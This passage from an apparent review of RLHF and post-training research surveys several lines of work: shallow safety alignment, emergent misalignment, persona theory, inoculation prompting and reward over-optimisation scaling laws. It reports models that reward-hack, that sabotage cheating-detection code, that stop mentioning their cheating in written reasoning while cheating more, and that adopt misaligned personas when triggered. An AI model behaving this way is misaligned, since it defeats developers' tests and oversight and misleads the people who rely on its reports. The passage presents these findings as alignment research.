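The KL penalty favours such shallow changes. Suppose a base model opens with a refusal 1% of the time and, having done so, nearly always carries on refusing. Making that opening certain adds 4.6 nats to the KL divergence from the base model, and the rest of the answer adds almost nothing. Once nearly every sampled answer begins with a refusal, reinforcement learning has little opportunity to correct what follows other openings. Those pretrained continuations remain largely as they were, which makes safety depend heavily on the opening words.

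Qi and colleagues also trained a model on answers that start badly and then turn into a refusal, and its safety extended further into the answer. So the shallowness they measured is due largely to the choice of training examples and need not be a permanent feature of post-training.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers also concentrates its changes in a few places, not all of them at the start. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way. They measured how much the next-token probabilities had changed at each position in the trained models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. Training with the SimpleRL recipe left over 98% of positions almost unchanged, and DAPO left more than 83% almost unchanged even though it has no KL penalty. The average change was largest near the beginning of a solution and rose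 slightly again at the end.

Some of this sparsity is unsurprising. Many tokens in a solution are numerals and operators that the preceding text largely determines, so two competent models should produce the same ones. Swapping tokens between the models was more informative. The base model solved about 8% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the SimpleRL model solved about 25%. Meng and colleagues generated answers with the base model but took the next token from the SimpleRL model wherever their predictions differed strongly. Changing fewer than 40 tokens per answer, under 4% of the total, raised the base model's score to 25%. When they generated answers with the SimpleRL model instead, fewer than 30 tokens from the base model lowered its score to 8%.

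The base model's tokens mostly looked reasonable in context. Training had also mostly shifted probability among words that were already likely under the base model, instead of introducing new ones. The old way of solving a problem was therefore still available at a small number of points where the solution could change direction. DAPO, which improved the model more, needed more swaps in both directions and sometimes overrode the base model's confident choices. Supervised fine-tuning changed a much larger share of positions. These were mathematics problems with known answers, and human feedback on open-ended writing could distribute its changes differently.

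In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) located components of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, that pushed the next word towards insults and obscenities. They then trained the model with DPO on about 24,000 automatically generated pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its score on an automatic toxicity measure fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

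The toxic components barely changed. Training made small adjustments elsewhere that shifted the network's internal state, so the components became active less often. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic circuits. A small manual change inside the network undid the bypass and brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. This fits with the finding that InstructGPT scored higher for toxicity than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for offensive language. But GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and a large model after several stages of post-training may handle toxicity in other ways.

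### Where the feedback did not reach

Human feedback labels cover a limited range of situations. The model may not extend good behaviour to other situations, and a test that resembles the training prompts will not reveal a failure to generalise.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

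Anthropic then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, which involve a series of steps with tools. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked. Safety training with more varied prompts was an effective remedy, so the failure came at least partly from the narrow range of prompts used for feedback.

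The researchers had added documents about the cheating to the training data and rewarded it directly with reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not estimate how often habits learned from internet text survive RLHF. It does show that feedback can suppress a behaviour in one setting and leave it intact in another within the same model.

Feedback can also suppress the signs of a behaviour while the behaviour continues. In October 2026, Google reported an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The training penalised the model for shortcuts that it discussed in its written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common.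 The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention that it was cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of cheating solutions, those the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore a change in wording. Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty had no access to the reasoning. The model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline.

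This was not human feedback, and shortcuts a model discovers during reinforcement learning are not habits from internet text. But human raters face a similar limit, because they can only penalise what they notice. Training can lower the penalty by removing a behaviour's visible signs, which may take a smaller change to the model than removing the behaviour itself.

### The case that training rewrites the model

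Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF adjust the same parameters that hold a model's knowledge and skills. For this reason, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that some people are wrong to conclude from evidence like this that post-training is a thin layer over an unchanged base model. The base model is not neutral either, since it already reflects the norms and omissions of its text. A company can add or remove filters that run outside the model without any training. Lin argues that confusing these filters with post-training leads people to believe that alignment is easily reversible and has no downsides.

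Elcock and colleagues' measurements inside their models offer some support. As supervised fine-tuning continued, some behaviours, such as flattery, got worse and then partly recovered, but the models' internal state kept moving away from its starting point. A model whose behaviour returns to an earlier level may therefore have reached that level in a different way, so similar test scores do not prove that the original model has returned.

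A behaviour can still survive when parameters are shared. Lee and colleagues' DPO run adjusted weights throughout GPT-2 but left the toxic components almost unchanged. The disagreement is partly about what would count as removal. One useful measure compares the training needed to restore a behaviour with the training needed to teach it to a similar model that never had it. If the two amounts were equal, the behaviour would be gone for most practical purposes, but if relearning took far less, something must have survived. The rebound experiments lack this comparison because pretraining had already exposed every model in them to both kinds of text.

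Lin's own example falls between the two positions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose parameters are public, avoids questions about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests or gives official answers. Part of this comes from filters in the company's app and part from the model's parameters. Other groups have since modified the parameters so that the model answers such questions and keeps most of its reasoning ability. Lin concludes that the censorship is a "substantial but partly editable component of the learned policy". The same description fits safety training in open models, where later training can weaken refusals, sometimes even when the new data are harmless.

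## How does pretraining shape what a model learns from new labels?

A preference label records only which answer a person preferred. The model being trained has to infer why, and what the same person would prefer on a different question, using concepts from its pretraining. In RLHF this happens twice, because developers normally build both the reward model and the policy from a pretrained language model.

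A small penalty coefficient also magnifies any biases the reward model inherited from pretraining, so it reduces pretraining's influence less than the formula for the optimum suggests.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured such leanings in ten leading reward models from the public leaderboard RewardBench, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. The method came from an earlier study, which had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference labels.

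For the new study, the researchers wrote 54 variants of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They scored 263 words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did when the question asked for the best thing, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models weren't simply ranking certain words higher whatever the question.

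The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. Christian and colleagues call this medium, though the usual convention puts it between small (0.2) and medium (0.5). Both families, however, had more communion words (like "Love") than agency words (like "Freedom") among their ten highest-scoring tokens for the best thing. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

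The results were less clear with a second dictionary, of moral terms. Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But only the difference in care words reversed as expected when the question was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity pointed the same way for both questions, so they may reflect a bias toward the words more than toward the values.

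### Tracing the difference to pretraining

To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues turned from reward models to two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and measured the probability each assigned to 82 of the nouns as answers. The same pattern appeared in both the versions that Google and Meta had tuned to follow instructions and the versions that had only been pretrained, so at least part of the difference existed before training on any preference labels.

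They also used the relation behind DPO, which reads a score off the ratio of two models' probabilities. It allows researchers to treat Llama as if it were Gemma after feedback training, and to ask what that feedback would have rewarded. A plain log ratio gives extreme values for tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

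p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives a token 1% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.76. If the probabilities are one in a billion and one in a million, the ratio is larger but the score is almost zero.

Of the roughly 85,500 tokens that the two models share, "Freedom" scored highest. "Love" came second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. In the same comparison across all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), "Freedom" beat "Love" every time, and the gap mostly grew with model size. These pairings used instruction-tuned models, so Meta's and Google's post-training may account for some of the gap. The direct evidence about pretraining comes from the two small models.

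### How many labels does it take to close the gap?

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their starting point, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and training settings. When they used about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then stayed roughly constant. The labels moved both models closer to each other. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

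The researchers then used a second collection to vary the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More labels shrank the gap between Llama and Gemma, but offsetting it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A third starting model, Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma, and its gap with the other two remained at 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models that other researchers had trained on over 630,000 pairs still differed markedly. But their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to write text, and that term may also have preserved its leanings.

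A developer could collect a hundred thousand pairs, since InstructGPT's rankings yielded hundreds of thousands. Getting relevant labels is harder, because few in a general collection concern whether love or freedom is greater. If the labels don't cover a question, the reward model's starting point largely determines the answer. Labels about that question might close the gap with far fewer pairs, but the experiments did not test this. The training method may also have preserved more of the starting point than usual, because it adjusted a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed.

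The effect on an assistant's users is unknown because Christian and colleagues scored mostly one-word answers and did not train a policy against their reward models. A leaning that affects whether a reward model scores "Love" or "Freedom" higher could have little influence on a page of advice about changing jobs, or it could shift thousands of such pages slightly in the same direction.

### Training as evidence about a character

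The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in February 2026, gives a broader account of how pretraining shapes later learning. A base model can write in the voice of many characters, and the theory treats it as assigning each one a probability of being the Assistant. Training on an answer raises the probability of the characters who would have given it and lowers the probability of the others, which again follows Bayes' rule but applies it to characters instead of answers.

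Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 99% probability of being a careful helper and a 1% probability of being a malicious one. A user asks for an ordinary program, and the training answer contains a hidden security hole. If the careful helper would write such a hole once in 1,000 programs and the malicious one once in five, the malicious one is 200 times as likely to have written this answer. The odds that the Assistant is malicious therefore rise from 1 to 99 to about 2 to 1. If the user had instead asked for a program with a security hole to show a class, both characters would comply about equally often, so the same code would leave the odds at about 1 to 99.

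Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, and there are many other candidate characters, including the careless programmer. But the theory implies that learning a narrow habit can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, and that the effect should depend on what the habit suggests about the character. Two lines of experiments provide evidence on this.

### Emergent misalignment

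In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security holes that nobody had asked for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. This second control is close to the classroom example above, and the persona selection model would predict its result.

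*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same broad misalignment in models trained on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. It also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example. The researchers infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the models' written reasoning mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

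Wang and colleagues looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pretraining text. One feature, which they named the toxic persona, was active in all the misaligned models. In pretraining documents, it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the feature made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

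In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature made 62% of answers to test questions misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

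However, training on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while training on question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. The persona selection model can accommodate this, since a villainous answer from the Assistant is much stronger evidence about the Assistant's character than a story about a villain. But a language model had written the pairs and not the documents, so Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the format or the phrasing made the difference.

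Researchers have proposed competing explanations of emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) presents it as an erosion of safety training, which resembles the elasticity theory's claim that later training undoes alignment. Wang and colleagues' results count against the simplest form of this explanation. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. That version was not broadly hostile beforehand, but it became about as misaligned as the standard one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two other possible explanations, the intent or context that the data imply and properties of the training process itself, and treats the question as open.

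### Inoculation prompting

If the effect of training on an answer depends on what the answer implies, changing the prompt should change what the model learns. Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The instruction is left out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training data was insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misalignment, but the model still learned to write insecure code. Telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors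 also worked, but a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention errors did not.

Tan and colleagues attribute this to how surprising the answer is to the model. If the instruction already makes the Spanish answer likely, the training penalty is small and puts little pressure on the model to change its general behavior. This is compatible with the persona selection model, in which an answer that every candidate persona would give is not evidence for any of them. In a further test, they first taught Qwen2.5-7B that someone called Bob speaks Spanish and someone called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did, so an association from earlier training determined what the model learned from the new examples. "You are Alice" was clearly weaker, and the researchers do not know why.

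Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) also studied the method at the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained models on several kinds of flawed data, including programs that cheat by passing only the visible test. Instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training generally protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, a Qwen base model, none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, but inoculation still worked.

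Small changes in wording also had large effects. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected the model far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Few people would infer different things about someone's character from those two instructions, so the persona selection model does not obviously explain the difference.

The most serious complication is that an inoculated model can still show the behaviour when a trigger appears in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on the insecure code that users had requested for teaching. As before, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned.

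In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, a method called inoculation, mostly prevented this when the model was tested without the instruction. When the researchers included the instruction in the test prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also led the model to identify as Hitler in a substantial share of answers, although the rates varied a great deal between training runs.

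If the model had simply learned to play a part on request, the opposite instruction should not have triggered the behaviour. Similarity between internal states seems to matter as well as the prompt's meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive a behaviour most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation instruction produces. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that a model can learn conditional personas, showing quite different characters in response to different cues. This significantly revises the idea of one Assistant whose traits govern everything the model does.

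The problem is smaller when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the original inoculation instruction 11.6% of the time after training on its own text, and 21.6% of the time after training on another model's. Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for production models, where it substantially reduced emergent misalignment.

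### Does the theory predict or only explain?

A theory about characters, such as the persona selection model, can be made to fit many results. Careless or poorly trained programmers write most of the insecure code on the internet, and very little of it is sabotage. If training on insecure code had produced a sloppy but friendly assistant, supporters of the persona selection model could have claimed that result too.

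Defenders reply that the training examples did not look like ordinary carelessness, because the answers inserted security holes into simple programs for no apparent reason. They add that the rarity of malice doesn't matter, since the claim is only that training makes malicious behaviour more common. The second point is sound, but it predicts only that malicious behaviour will increase, not by how much. Other results are harder to explain with both accounts. For example, training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

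Predictions made in advance would be more convincing, and Amram (2026) tested one in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*. If post-training selects a character that the base model already knows, the base model should be able to recognise that character's writing. Amram told a post-trained model, Olmo 3 7B, to secretly wish the user harm but act helpfully, and collected its answers to everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives you too much change. Filters removed any answer that looked suspicious.

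The base model then gave each answer two probabilities, one following a description of a secretly harmful assistant and one following a neutral description. Amram summed the log ratios of these probabilities over 30 answers. The totals separated the secretly harmful assistant from the ordinary one with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked directly which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the post-trained Olmo model scored 0.36.

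This is good evidence that a post-trained model keeps the base model's associations between characters and ways of writing. It is weaker evidence about training, because the hidden intention came from an instruction rather than from labels. The method also failed when the model wrote sequences of numbers under the same hidden intention (0.52).

### Would it survive much more reinforcement learning?

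Marks and colleagues doubt that characters explain everything an assistant does. In one of their tests, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide the task, with heads for a simple probability problem and tails for a program to poison a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's message instead of replying to it, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed what the model writes outside the Assistant's turns. The Assistant's traits may simply carry over to other characters the model writes, or the network may have acquired preferences that belong to no character.

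They also describe how a goal could arise without any character having it. A model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to whichever character holds the user's attention. None of the characters would want to prolong the conversation, but the system as a whole would behave as if it wanted to.

Marks and colleagues expect characters to matter mainly because post-training teaches little that is fundamentally new, and because reusing an existing character is the easiest way to fit the training data. The first reason may weaken as reinforcement learning grows. Networks that start from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human text to supply characters, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour by itself. Marks and colleagues expect that post-training on a much larger scale would give such behaviour more opportunity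 to develop. Their impression was that the theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training expanded considerably, but they did not measure this.

Some critics expect long training on difficult tasks to gradually distort the Assistant rather than replace it. The Assistant might come to count a convenient falsehood as honest if it helps finish the task, and useful habits such as acquiring resources might turn into goals. It would still descend from a pretrained character but would not resemble anyone in the pretraining text. Either distortion or replacement could lead a model to game its tests or seek power, so it would be hard to tell from behaviour alone which had occurred.

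## When does further training for raters' approval make answers worse?

A reward model's score is an estimate of what people prefer. Early in training, most of the rise in score comes from better answers. Later, more of it comes from answers that the reward model overrates. Eventually people like the answers less while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured this effect by training policies to summarise Reddit posts with a range of penalty coefficients and asking labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the labellers' preference for them fell, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level when the researchers instead optimised ROUGE,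 an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary.

### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, training turns a measure, the reward model's score, into a target.

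Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does score higher, even on new prompts, but the score is no longer a good guide to what people want.

Lambert also describes a test by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of preference labels in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first reward model's score no longer carried over to the second's. This test can't detect errors that both reward models share.

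### A model in place of the raters

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes too many judgements to buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a model as the rater. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, as the true quality of an answer.

The gold model scored both answers in 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as the preferred one. Gao and his co-authors trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of these smaller models, called proxies, and tracked the gold score of the policy's answers. They set the scale so that the reference model's answers averaged zero and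 the gold scores had a variance of one.

One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single question vary erratically, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve that rises and then falls.

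### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score well:

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

The coefficients a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and reward model. (The paper writes them as α and β, but this β is not the penalty coefficient.) A large a means quality rises quickly at first, and a large b means the decline comes early.

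For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the divergence is a²/(4b²) nats and the gold score is a²/(4b). The score returns to zero at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times as large as at the peak.

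For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b × log d, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at exp(2a/b − 2) nats, with a gold score of b × exp(a/b − 1). The curve returns to zero when log d = a/b, at exp(2a/b) nats, which is always e² (about 7.4) times the divergence at the peak.

With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve looks like this:

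| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 (peak) | 1.36 |
| 12 | 1.31 |
| 20 | 1.12 |
| 40 | 0.49 |
| 55 | 0 |
| 100 | −1.51 |

Between 4 and 12 nats, the score stays within 4% of its peak, so a developer who stops a little early or late loses little. At 55 nats the policy is no better than the reference model, and at 100 it is much worse. The peak is very sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79.

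Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and it also needed more to reach the decline. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

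### What moves the peak

Larger reward models lowered b smoothly and left a almost unchanged for reinforcement learning, so quality peaked later and higher.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Guessing gives a prediction penalty of 0.693. One pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655, while four passes through 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.684. The extra passes did not improve the gold score.

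A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both. This comparison covers only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given divergence, but its gold score was no better. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Lambert disagrees with them and holds that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given divergence. If Gao and colleagues are right, the penalty is mainly useful for choosing a stopping point and won't improve the best answers that training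 against a given reward model can produce.

#### Fresh labels between rounds

A developer can also pause training, collect labels on the policy's new answers, train a new reward model and resume. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold score. In the example above, four rounds would add 1.9 points at the old peak, more than doubling the gain. This assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the rounds' distances add up to d.

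Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. The reward models became more reliable each round, especially when trained on all the labels collected so far. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Starting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model worked reliably, but policies that carried over damage from an early round often failed to recover.

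### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions centred on zero. The expected quality of an answer with proxy score s is then

s × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 is worth 1 on average. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The top-scoring answer is likewise usually worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so quality would keep rising.

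Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They attribute the b term mainly to such failures, and they attribute the gap between a and the proxy's early slope mainly to noise.

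Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that, under best-of-n, average quality changes direction at most once as n grows, which would let a developer stop at the first decline. But the theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, and it does not hold for all of them. If the only good answers are those between the 50th and 60th percentiles of proxy score and those in the top 0.1%, the chance of returning a good answer is 10.1% with one draw, 11.2% with two, 2% with 20 and almost 100% with 10,000. Quality then rises, falls and rises again. The single rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' averages is therefore an empirical finding about their reward models, and a different reward model could behave otherwise.

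### How far can more labels raise the ceiling?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* in September 2026. In their formula, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the smaller of √K and √(log M), where K is the divergence budget in nats and M is the number of comparisons.

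#### The proof

Their model has a large pool of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The labels compare M pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards, and the reference policy knows nothing about the rewards either. Under these assumptions, no policy can beat the average by more than

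σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality on how far a change in a distribution can move an average. For every t > 0, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The gain is therefore at most one standard deviation of reward at half a nat, two at 2 nats, and three at 4.5 nats. This would explain the early square-root rise in RLHF experiments, which Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation does not explain.

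M limits the possible gain because the labels carry information only about the answers in the M pairs. Those pairs contain at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing an unlabelled answer gains nothing on average, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the labelled ones. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of choosing an average answer instead.

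Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this upper bound by taking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair. If the labels have no noise, these comparisons reveal the full ranking of those answers. Because log √M is half of log M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when both budgets are large. With noisy labels, the gain scales the same way but with a smaller constant.

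#### A hundred times more labels

The table gives the upper bound in standard deviations of true reward when the divergence budget is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Ceiling if every answer is relevant (p = 1) | Ceiling if 1 in 100 is relevant (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 10,000,000 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

With p = 1, going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 27%, and the next hundredfold increase adds 17%. The gain is larger when few comparisons bear on any one prompt. With p = 0.01, the first hundredfold increase adds 58%. In both cases, later increases add less.

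The useful amount of divergence also grows slowly with the number of labels. Once 2pM is large, a hundred times more labels raise it by only about 4.6 nats (the natural logarithm of 100).

The theorem limits how much answers can improve, but it doesn't show that further training makes them worse. Its ideal proxy is the expected reward given the labels, and a policy that maximises this never does worse, on average, than its score. In practice, answers get worse because reward models fall short of this ideal.

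#### The experiment

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, formed 300 pairs per prompt, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts.

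For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992. A line in log M did almost as well (0.990), while lines in √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fitted badly. The data clearly support strongly diminishing returns, but for this proxy they aren't enough to distinguish √(log M) from log M. With noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted better than log M for the two larger proxies, and the difference was statistically significant. With noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold score, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

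The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so part of the benefit may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of labels. They also reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training a policy.

Returns also diminish with human labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, each doubling of the number of comparisons, between 8,000 and 64,000, raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%. Doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%.

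### The same decline without a reward model

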